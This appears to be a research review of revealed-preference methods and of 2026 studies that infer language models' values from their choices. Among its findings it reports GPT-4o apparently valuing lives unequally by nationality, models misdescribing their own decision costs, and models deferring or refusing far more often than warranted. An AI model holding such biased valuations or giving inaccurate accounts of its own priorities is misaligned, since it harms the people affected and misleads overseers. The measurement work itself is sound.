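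Their running example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is cheaper whenever

$$q > c.$$

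The doctor's values therefore appear as a threshold. If she treats patients whose risk is above 20% and sends the others home, c is 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

How often she treats people reveals much less. A doctor with the same threshold would treat nearly everyone in a ward full of very sick patients and hardly anyone at a routine check-up. Clear cases reveal nothing, because all doctors treat a definite heart attack and leave a healthy patient untreated. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if all the cases are clear, no number of decisions will reveal c.

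With uncertain cases, the number of decisions that is enough to estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon},$$

where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are twenty times rarer, the observer needs nearly 1,500.

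The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best use of those two. An observer who knows this can recalculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and look for the threshold as before. An observer who doesn't know which measurements she uses may still be able to find c, but this requires an additional technical assumption and many more decisions. Halving the error then takes up to about four times as many decisions, instead of twice as many.

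By contrast, Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones can't determine c, even with unlimited data. The observer also needs to know what kind of mistakes she makes.

This is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's result, because Laidlaw and Russell assume things the impossibility argument doesn't. They assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die and keeps failing. They also assume that she makes the best use of the information she considers, and that the observer knows the true risks. The last assumption matters a lot in practice. If the doctor thinks a 10% risk is 20%, and treats patients whose risk she believes is above 20%, the observer will put her threshold at 10% and infer that she considers a missed heart attack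 nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it four times as bad. The observer has mistaken her false belief for a value, as with the prize in the box.

### What the model needs for learners, habits and blocks

For an agent that learns from a single trial, such as Ben with his oysters, the model has to include what the agent believes and how experience changes those beliefs. Evans and colleagues' model has part of this, and work on inverse bandits adds learning from payoffs that the observer can't see. The model must also let a single event cause a hundred refusals, so that it doesn't count each refusal as new evidence about oysters. If the illness changed the taste itself, as with Garcia's rats, the model also needs separate reward functions for before and after the illness, and an observer whose record starts after the illness can infer only the second.

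Habits need a different addition. In the standard setup, the agent's policy depends only on its current state, so the state has to include how often the agent has done the same thing before. A simple softmax version for two options, at temperature 1, is

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (U_A - U_B) + h,$$

where h is the pull of habit toward A. If the agent picks A 80% of the time, the two terms add up to 1.39, and no amount of the same record will separate them. Outcome devaluation can. Suppose an experimenter makes the outcome of A worth no more to the agent than the outcome of B, and the agent still picks A 70% of the time. Then h is about 0.85, and the original difference in utility was about 0.54. This relies on the devaluation having worked and on the habit having stayed the same.

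To represent a blocked action, the model has to distinguish the options the observer sees from the options the agent chooses from. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that errors about the available options can be catastrophic for reward inference. The delivery robot's observer could start with a 10% probability that the software blocks Mill Street. If an unblocked robot would use the street on 5% of trips, a hundred trips without it raise that probability to about 95%. But an unblocked robot might dislike the street so much that it would never use it. The hundred trips fit that explanation and blocking equally well, so they don't change the odds between the two. To tell them apart, the observer would have to make the detour longer or read the software.

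## What can revealed-preference methods establish about an AI system?

Researchers can study an AI system more closely than a person. They can ask it thousands of questions with any menu of options, and sometimes they can read the numbers that determine its answers. In 2026, several groups used these advantages to apply revealed-preference methods to language models.

### Checking choices for contradictions

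Researchers can check whether a model's choices contradict one another. For spending decisions, economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. If a shopper buys bundle x when they could have afforded y, and on another day buys y when they could have afforded z, then they rank x at least as high as z. They break the axiom if they buy z when x would have cost less than z.

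Suppose an AI assistant has $10 to spend on fruit on each of two days. On Monday, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each bundle would have cost only $8 on the other day, so the assistant could have bought either one on both days. Each bundle would therefore have to rank above the other, which no consistent ranking allows. If it had bought 6 apples and 2 oranges on Monday and 2 apples and 6 oranges on Tuesday, its choices could have fit a single ranking, because each bundle would have cost $14 on the other day.

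The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases obeys the axiom exactly when some sensible utility function explains all of them. "Sensible" here means continuous, increasing in every good, and with diminishing returns. To find out whether such a function exists, we look for a utility u for each bundle and a positive number λ for each day, the value of an extra dollar, such that

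$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

for every pair of days s and t, where p is the list of prices and x is the bundle bought. For the assistant that failed, this requires Tuesday's utility to be lower than Monday's by at least 2λ, and Monday's to be lower than Tuesday's by at least 2λ, which is impossible.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using theorems like this to evaluate language models and perhaps to train them. A researcher would write synthetic shopping problems, give the model a fixed role, and ask it to spend its budget at many different prices. The test doesn't require correct answers, because it only compares the model's choices with each other. The researcher then computes how far the model is from passing. A common measure is the largest share of each budget that we could count as available without finding a contradiction, which is 0.8 for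 the assistant above. Andrews suggests wording each problem in several ways, so that a model whose choices change with the wording gets a worse score. The paper also describes similar tests for stated probabilities and bets.

Because Afriat's theorem works in both directions, a model that passes has met every requirement of utility maximisation for those choices. But passing can be easy. An assistant that divided its $10 at random on both days would fail only one time in nine, because failing requires spending less than a third of the money on the cheaper fruit both times. A serious test needs many budgets and preferably many goods. Andrews cites work by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, better than people in comparable experiments, but the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

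Even a demanding test can't show why the model chose as it did. An assistant that spends everything on apples, whatever the prices, passes every such test, and a utility function that values only apples explains its choices. But it would make the same purchases if it always bought the first item on a fixed list, or if a software fault stopped it from ordering oranges. Andrews says that coherence isn't enough and that the utility function behind a perfect score could be terrible.

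Choices without prices can also pass a consistency test without reflecting a preference. Suppose a support assistant goes down a stored list of actions (send a standard reply, file a bug report, offer a refund, call a manager) and takes the first one that its safety filter allows. For any ticket, it behaves as if it ranked the safe actions in that order. Removing an action from the menu never produces a contradiction, so the assistant passes, even if the order is just a habit or the filter has blocked everything except calling a manager. Shuffling the menu would expose an assistant that takes whatever is listed first, but not one that follows its own stored order.

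PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* describes tests like this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In each of five kinds of workplace decision, between 74% and 92% of cases passed a strict check for contradictions. In one failure, the model chose to phone a job applicant rather than put the application on hold, but it chose the hold when rejecting the applicant was also an option. This is a real contradiction if the options mean the same thing on both menus. Other failures are harder to interpret. In severe content-moderation cases, the model sometimes refused to pick any mild action. The test counted this as a contradiction, although PrefGraph suggests it is better seen as a hard constraint. So an action the model won't take can lead to a perfect score or a failure, depending on what else is on the menu.

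### Reading a model's scores as utilities

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a prompt makes the model answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B", the choice follows the conditional logit model exactly, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise. An economist can therefore read the model's utilities directly and already knows the shape of the noise, without having to estimate utilities from choices and assume a shape, as in studies of people.

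The researchers asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. Seven had public weights: Mistral's Ministral 3 and two models each from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For these five, the researchers mostly estimated choice probabilities by asking the same question many times. All twelve models answered without reasoning first.

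Before estimating any preferences, the researchers ran six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Diagnostic | What the model should do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all its probability on the labels in the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give A and B equal probability if they are the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio that has a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
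| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Independence | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well wherever the numbers in the prompt should matter. Every model was also averse to risk, but to different degrees. The researchers fitted the utility function

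$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Their estimates of β ran from about 0.003 for the Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 40%, a Qwen model should take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. Anyone who lets a model invest for them without mentioning risk will therefore get a portfolio that depends on which company's model they use.

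The failures came from details that shouldn't affect the choice, such as a portfolio's label. Qwen3 14B scored 0.001 on reflexivity, which means it picked the same label about 99.95% of the time when both portfolios were identical. Choosing that consistently implies a gap of about 7.6 between the two portfolios' scores. An extra percentage point of return adds about 0.63 to this model's score for a portfolio, so the label alone had the same effect as about 12 points of return. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because they find the bias only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so, and then it hardly matters which one the user gets. They also ask most questions twice with the labels swapped, which cancels any constant bias. But two identical portfolios can't differ in value, so at least in these cases the gap in scores measured something other than value.

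Adding a worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the original two. Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score, 0.122, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 15. These scores don't compare models fairly, though, because a model that barely distinguishes between portfolios has only weak preferences to change. Llama 3.1 8B had the best independence score, 0.920, but an extra point of return raises the score it gives a portfolio by only 0.04. Converted roughly into points of return, the third portfolio shifted Llama's comparison of the original two by 4 points and Gemma's by 2.

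A more basic objection to treating the scores as utilities is that the mathematics applies to every token a language model produces, including its answers to factual questions. A model completing "The capital of France is" gives a much higher score to "Paris" than to "Lyon", but nobody would conclude that it prefers Paris. A label's score shows how likely the model is to write that label, and further evidence is needed to show that the model values what the label stands for. Buchanan and Foster accept that the axioms don't follow from the mathematics, so they test the axioms separately. Passing those tests shows that the scores behave like utilities in one kind of decision.

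They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose like an investor with a given level of risk aversion. For risk-aversion targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, their method gave estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on menus the model hadn't seen in training. This is strong evidence that the method accurately measures the rule behind a model's choices. But this result doesn't answer the objection, because the training worked by adjusting the gap between the scores for "A" and "B".

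### Asking for beliefs before fitting costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask the model what it believes so that they don't mistake its beliefs for its values. They describe a patient and ask how likely the patient is to have some condition. In a separate conversation, they describe the same patient and ask for a diagnosis, which the model may decline to give. Then they look for the penalties for different outcomes that best explain its decisions.

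If p is the model's stated probability that the patient has the condition, the expected costs of its three options are

$$\text{yes: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{no: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D,$$

where the costs are those of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. The model should say no when p is below 12.5%, say yes when it is above 50%, and defer in between. The researchers assume softmax noise, so they can estimate only the ratios between the costs.

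They used two sets of patient records, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two statistical models that clinicians had specified, on fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

| Model | Decisions that fit the estimated costs | Decisions that fit the costs the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% |
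| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% |

The models were poor at describing their own priorities, and usually exaggerated how much worse they considered a false negative than a false positive. The comparison somewhat favors the estimated costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Some of the agreement between those costs and the decisions may also be trivial. In some settings a model deferred nearly every time, which a deferral cost near zero can explain without revealing much about how the model weighs the two kinds of error.

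When the question included the model's own probability estimate, between 85% and 100% of decisions fitted the newly estimated costs, but those costs had changed. The models deferred much less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although the question contained no new information about the patient. If the estimated costs were stable values, showing a model its own probability estimate shouldn't change them.

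Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The estimated ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. To test whether the method could predict how much the instructions would help, the researchers calculated how much each model would improve if it fully adopted the new costs. This predicted improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs estimated from the decisions made after the instruction, but that tests how well the behavioral model fits, since those are the same decisions whose effect it is meant to explain.

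The method depends on the model acting on its stated probabilities. Adding random errors to those probabilities or averaging five answers barely changed the estimated costs. A consistent error would matter more because it would bias the estimated costs, as it did for the doctor who overestimated her patients' risks.

### Separating the user's preferences from the AI's own

An AI agent that shops or books travel for someone may follow that person's preferences on some occasions and its own on others. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, represents this as a mixture. The probability that the AI picks option x from menu S is

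$$P(x \mid S) = \alpha\,P_{\text{user}}(x \mid S) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{own}}(x \mid S),$$

where the first probability on the right is the user's and the second is the one the AI would have if it acted alone. Both follow Luce's rule, each with its own set of weights. The number α is the AI's compliance, the share of occasions on which it follows the user.

In one of Suleymanov's examples, the user's weights for x, y and z are in the ratio 3:2:1, the AI's are 1:2:3, and α is one half. Offered all three, the AI picks each a third of the time and looks indifferent. Without z, the user would pick x 60% of the time and the AI by itself would pick it 33% of the time, so the mixture picks x about 47% of the time. The odds of x against y have changed from 1:1 to 7:8. A single set of weights under Luce's rule couldn't produce that change, and Suleymanov uses changes like this to separate the two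 sets of preferences.

An observer who sees both the user's choices and the AI's can recover α and both sets of weights (up to scale) if the choices differ. If the choices are identical, the observer can't tell whether the AI shares the user's preferences or has different ones and always defers to the user. An observer who sees only the AI's choices needs at least four options. They can then nearly always recover both sets of weights, but can't tell which set is the user's, so an AI that follows the user 75% of the time looks the same as one that follows the user 25% of the time.

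These results assume that both sets of preferences follow Luce's rule exactly, that compliance is the same on every menu, and that the observer knows the choice probabilities. In practice, the observer has to estimate those probabilities, which can take many choices. In the example, it would take nearly 900 choices between x and y to reduce the margin of error to the difference between 47% and 50%.

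Changes in the odds can also have other causes. In the portfolio experiment, the odds changed when researchers added a plainly worse option, even though the models weren't acting for anyone. An observer applying the mixture model to those choices might infer two sets of preferences when the models were only reacting to the menu. An observer who also has the user's choices can check for this by estimating α from each pair of menus that allows it, since the estimates must all be the same if the mixture model is right.

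### When choices work better than instructions

Choices can be a good way for people to tell an AI what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. It got 74% right when it had seen a person's earlier choices, 71% when it had read their instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with instructions, as long as they weren't choices nearly everyone would make the same way.

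The instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to describe their preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, it predicted 73% of the later choices correctly. People whose choices departed more often from expected utility theory gained the most from showing their choices, perhaps because such preferences are harder to put into words. Instructions still worked better for 28% of people. Most people couldn't tell which method suited them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

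Ellis and Huang measured success by whether the AI predicted what people chose next, so their result doesn't show that the choices were good for those people. It does show that a short record of choices can be useful for prediction even when it doesn't establish why people made them. A standard economic model did about as well as Claude, at 75%.

### Learning, exposure and blocked options

Suppose a travel assistant keeps notes on past trips, and ever since an airline canceled a flight the assistant had booked, it has refused that airline, even when the fare is $100 lower. Its choices pass the axiom tests because it always ranks the airline last. A researcher reading its scores would also find a strong dislike, but could delete the note and check the scores again. Yamin and colleagues' method does best here. If the assistant says that the airline cancels 60% of its flights, its refusal implies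 that it puts the cost of a cancellation at $167 or more. An observer who assumed that the assistant knew the true rate, say 2%, would infer at least $5,000. The mixture model could treat the refusal as the AI's own preference, although the assistant may only be mistaken about what would serve the user. Ellis and Huang's participants knew the odds of every lottery, so their experiment doesn't show how well an AI would do with choices distorted by one bad experience.

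Exposure to human text causes a different problem. Buchanan and Foster's public models had all had further training, and the researchers didn't compare them with versions from before that training, so the scores may partly reflect habits picked up from human text. Yamin and colleagues' models may defer so often partly because so much health writing tells people to see a doctor, and their method would record that as a low cost of deferring.

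The mixture model can fail to detect a user's influence on a trained model's choices. Reward training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy ideally multiplies each option's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose a model's starting probabilities for x, y and z are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 on every menu, and training multiplies them by the user's weights, 3 to 2 to 1. The trained model then picks the options in the ratio 3 to 4 to 3. These choices follow Luce's rule with a single set of weights that differs from the user's, so Suleymanov's method estimates compliance to be zero, even though the user's preferences influenced every choice.

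It gives the same answer when software blocks an option. If the user sometimes picks x and the AI never does, any compliance above zero would predict that the AI sometimes picks x too. One blocked hotel would make an assistant look completely disobedient, even if it follows the user in everything else. Reading the model's scores works better here, because a filter outside the model doesn't change them, so a researcher can see whether the model would have picked the option. If the model itself refuses, some of its probability may go to words outside the menu, which the completeness diagnostic would detect. The evidence is against a complete block in the models that nearly always deferred, since they made more diagnoses once the question included a probability.

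Written instructions have an advantage over records of past choices when someone has a firm rule. Carla, who keeps kosher, could show an assistant a hundred dinners without oysters, and it might still order her shrimp. Telling it that she keeps kosher would rule out both.

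## How does the way of asking change a language model's apparent preferences?

A language model's apparent preference between two options can depend on which option is listed first, how the question is worded and whether the model may decline to choose.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and asked each model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. This is a forced choice, because the model can't abstain or declare a tie. They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order and pooled the answers.

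To turn the answers into utilities, they used a random utility model with normally distributed disturbances. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If both variances are 1 and x's average is higher by 1, the model should pick x 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some pairs of outcomes and tested them on others.

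Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would form cycles in 25% of triples, so these models were responding to the content of the options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used for fitting.

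The most widely discussed result concerns human lives. By Mazeika and colleagues' estimate, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The calculation assumes that N lives in a country have a utility of a ln N + b, with a and b estimated separately for each country. Since ln 1 is zero, N American lives are worth one Japanese life when

$$\ln N = \frac{b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}}}{a_{\text{US}}}.$$

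If the difference in the numerator is 2.3 and a is 1, N is 10. If the model responded twice as strongly to the number of American lives, a would be 2 and N would be about 3.2. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from choices that hardly depend on how many people are saved.

Coherence is also fairly easy to achieve when the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid, because few random pairs are close. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, with ladders of seven graded options. The models followed the general direction of a ladder well, but on average they kept strictly to its order only 59.5% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found contradictions even with the wording and order fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but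 the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when models compared city populations, so the problem isn't limited to questions about values.

### What pooling the two orders hides

Language models often favor an option because of its position or label. In close comparisons, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick one. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Pooling the two orders turns "always A" into 50:50, which they found made the fitted utilities much more accurate for many models.

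Other experiments also found that order matters most when little else favors one option over another. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave models pairs of conflicting instructions written in different styles. Order had little effect in five of the six style comparisons, and in the exception neither style had much of an advantage. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told models the probability with which to pick each action, and the listing order mattered most when that probability was one half.

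But a model that always answers "A" may still have a preference. Suppose a model values the car at $4,500, and listing an option as A adds $2,500 to its value. When the sum is $3,000, the model will answer "A" in both orders, although it prefers the car by $1,500. It will also switch to the money at $10,000 and to the car at $1,000, as GPT-4o did. The better fit doesn't show that the model is indifferent either, because pooling cancels a constant lean toward one letter whether or not the model has a preference.

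Pooling can also make a strong preference look weak. Suppose a model answers "A" 60% of the time without regard to the options, and otherwise picks its favorite 90% of the time. Its pooled score for the favorite is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 66%. Separating the two orders distinguishes this model from one with a mild preference:

| Model | Picks the favorite when listed as A | Picks the favorite when listed as B | Pooled |
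|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Mild preference, no position bias | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Answers "A" 60% of the time, otherwise picks its favorite 90% of the time | 96% | 36% | 66% |

(In the first two rows, "favorite" just means one of the two options.)

Even with both figures, the observer has to assume how the order of the options affects the model's choices. If the model in the last row sometimes ignores the options and answers A out of habit, the 60-point gap is the share of habitual answers. In the other 40 of every 100 answers, it picks its favorite 36 times, or 90%. If being listed as A instead adds a fixed amount to an option's score, the observer should average the log odds, which gives 79%. The same record can therefore support an estimate of 66% (the plain average), 79% or 90%.

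Researchers disagree about whether the bias is toward an option's letter or its position. *GYROval* (2026) describes the dispute and concludes that reordering the options is still the only workable remedy for models available only through a company's servers. If the first option is always labeled A, swapping the options balances both kinds of bias but can't show which one affected the answers.

### A measure of position lock

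Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, measured how often this problem arises. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, chosen so that no law or rule decided the answer. For each dilemma they collected 40 answers, half in each order. They then computed a commitment score, the average over dilemmas of

$$2\,|P - 0.5|,$$

where P is the pooled share of answers for one of the options. The score is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if the model always makes the same choice. They also counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders.

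GPT-5.5 had a score of 0.95 and no locked dilemmas. Five other models scored between 0.77 and 0.80, with one to four locked dilemmas each. The three models with the lowest scores had the most locked dilemmas, and changing how the researchers accessed them changed the results a lot:

| Model | Score at first | Locked at first | Score with reasoning enabled | Locked with reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
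| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 100% | 0.63 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 61% | 0.64 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 50% | 0.67 | 17% |

Across the nine models, the score correlated at −0.986 with the share of locked dilemmas. Won and colleagues point out that this mostly follows from the definitions, because a locked dilemma usually has a pooled split near 50:50. A model that answered at random would also lock on some dilemmas by chance. With 20 answers in each order, it would have a 41.2% chance of a majority for A, the same chance of a majority for B, and would otherwise tie. The chance of the same majority in both orders is 2 × 0.412², or 34%, so it would lock on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas on average. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that, but Sonnet's 9 could be chance.

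Opus scored 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its letter followed the content, compared with 0.34 overall. Some of that increase is automatic, because selecting those dilemmas favors the ones where Opus was most decisive. But it also suggests that the overall score mixed fairly firm choices with a tendency to answer by letter.

Reasoning explains only part of the change. Opus's score had already risen to 0.66 when the researchers switched from Anthropic's command-line tool to direct access, with reasoning off in both cases. Even when they enabled reasoning at maximum effort, Opus used it on only 18% of the questions. If its repeated letters had meant settled indifference, its choices should have stayed near 50:50 however the researchers accessed the model. The new conditions may have created preferences instead of uncovering them, and Won and colleagues don't claim the higher scores are the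 true ones. But readers can't conclude from a low score that a model is neutral unless they also know how often it locked onto one letter.

The same caution applies to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which randomises the order of 500 items and reports a "decisiveness" score based on the same formula. It also applies to the finding that larger models have more decisive preferences, because position bias is rarer in larger models. When *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) excluded models with strong position bias, the link between capability and coherence weakened on one set of tasks and was no longer significant on another.

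### Allowing a neutral answer

Swapping the order of the options can't help if the model has no preference and the question requires one. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited whose life GPT-4o would save. They compared people from 11 countries in pairs, in both orders, and asked GPT-4o to rate its preference on a scale. When the scale had five points with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that answer every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. When they removed that answer, leaving four points, GPT-4o's ratings produced a ranking of countries.

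This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities more than others, but it doesn't refute it. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. "No preference" could be a stock answer that training rewarded, much as a person might say it to avoid sounding prejudiced. Khan and colleagues averaged over both orders, so position bias alone can't explain the ranking on the four-point scale, and something about the countries must have influenced the answers.

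That influence could be an association unrelated to the value of a life. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested this in a setting where the correct answer was indifference. They asked models to choose for an imaginary user, for example between a bright orange phone case and a gray one, and said the user had no consistent color preference. Then they changed the user's attitude to risk. Depending on the model, the color choice shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of test cases. When the prompt gave the user a definite color preference, at most 3.6% of cases shifted that much.

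In 515 of 800 further tests, the models correctly reported at least 90% of the time that the user had no preference, yet still shifted their choices by more than 15 points, so they hadn't overlooked the instruction. When the prompt didn't mention color, the shifts resembled those in the same models before any further training, so the link between risk and bright colors probably came from human text. A model forced to choose between a Japanese and an American life could similarly be relying on associations. However, these experiments concerned an imaginary user's preferences, and a model might handle its own differently.

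Adding a neutral answer doesn't reliably remove the unwanted shifts. When Ren and colleagues tried it, either the shifts stayed large or, in one model, the intended response to the user's attitude to risk fell to 13–29% of its usual strength. Models may also fail to use a neutral answer when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of someone's preferences that didn't settle the question, and the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide". A low abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has a definite preference.

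Some models refuse to choose even when the question doesn't invite a refusal. When accessed directly, Opus 4.8 refused 10.3% of Won and colleagues' questions, for example because a single-letter answer would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. It never refused when accessed through the command-line tool. In a separate test, adding general instructions for an AI agent reduced its refusals from 85 in 720 to none, so a researcher using a tool with built-in instructions might never learn that the model would otherwise refuse some questions.

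The program that records answers can also hide refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma, but Won and colleagues' original program found an "A" or "B" in the text of each refusal and counted it as a choice. This made the dilemma look locked until they corrected the program.

### Stated and revealed rankings

The answers a model is allowed to give also affect whether its stated values match its choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. For the stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values should take priority in general. For the revealed ranking, they gave each model 3,000 detailed dilemmas and credited each choice to the values behind it. The dilemmas were imagined, so the models didn't have to carry out their choices. The researchers measured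 agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

Mahajan and colleagues compared the values models said they preferred with the values they favored in dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between the two varied widely between models. When the researchers allowed "equal" and "it depends" in the stated part, models gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Dropping these answers and ranking the values by the rest raised the correlations markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below.

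The rise in agreement suggests that forced choices in the dilemmas contain real information, since they match the preferences the model states when it can also answer neutrally. It also suggests that many of the forced *stated* answers were close to noise, because replacing them with neutral answers improved the match. Those comparisons are probably where a forced choice is most likely to produce a preference that doesn't show up elsewhere.

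The fall is harder to interpret, because dropping neutral answers can leave very little data. The stated part had 1,200 questions, covering 240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings each. If a model is neutral on 95% of them, 60 answers remain. Each of the 16 values then appears in only 7.5 comparisons on average, so a few odd answers could rearrange the ranking. The dilemmas have the same problem when most answers are neutral. A correlation near zero might therefore mean that the model's stated preferences and choices disagree, or just that it gave too few definite answers to compare them. Mahajan and colleagues left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model at 95% would have stayed in.

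### Weak preferences or artifacts?

Forced choice may reveal preferences that are real but too weak to appear when a model isn't made to choose, or it may create preferences that the model wouldn't otherwise have.

The low rate of cycles and the accurate predictions favor the first reading for most of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, since position bias alone could produce neither. The higher correlation in the dilemmas also favors it, as does the car example, where GPT-4o's choice changed sensibly with the amount of money. The second reading has better support where the options are close or the model would rather not choose. GPT-4o's unanimous "No preference" and the ease with which irrelevant traits changed choices about color both support the second reading.

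Both are probably right about different comparisons. A model that picks $10,000 over a car in both orders probably has some stable tendency to favor the money, but a ranking of nationalities that appears only when the neutral answer is missing needs more evidence. Someone who defines a preference as a disposition to choose could reply that the ranking is still real, because the model has that disposition when it must choose. That disposition matters in software that accepts only "A" or "B", but the same model may not favor those nationalities when it can treat people equally.

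An experimenter could test the nationality result by combining the two designs, offering one Japanese life against two, five or nine American lives and keeping the "No preference" option. Khan and colleagues offered one life against one life, so a model that values everyone equally should answer "No preference". With unequal numbers, the same model should save the larger group. If GPT-4o consistently saved the one Japanese person, or said it had no preference, that would be much stronger evidence of an unequal exchange rate than a forced choice between equal numbers. Even then, "No preference" might only mean that the model refuses to weigh lives, so the experimenter should also try unequal numbers of people from the same country.

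### What researchers should report

Readers could judge such results more easily if researchers published the choice shares for each order as well as the pooled figure. A model that picks the favored country 60% of the time in both orders has a small but steady lean. One that picks it 100% of the time in one order and 20% in the other has the same pooled figure, but its answers depend mostly on position. Researchers who report a commitment score should also report the share of locked dilemmas and the share expected by chance.

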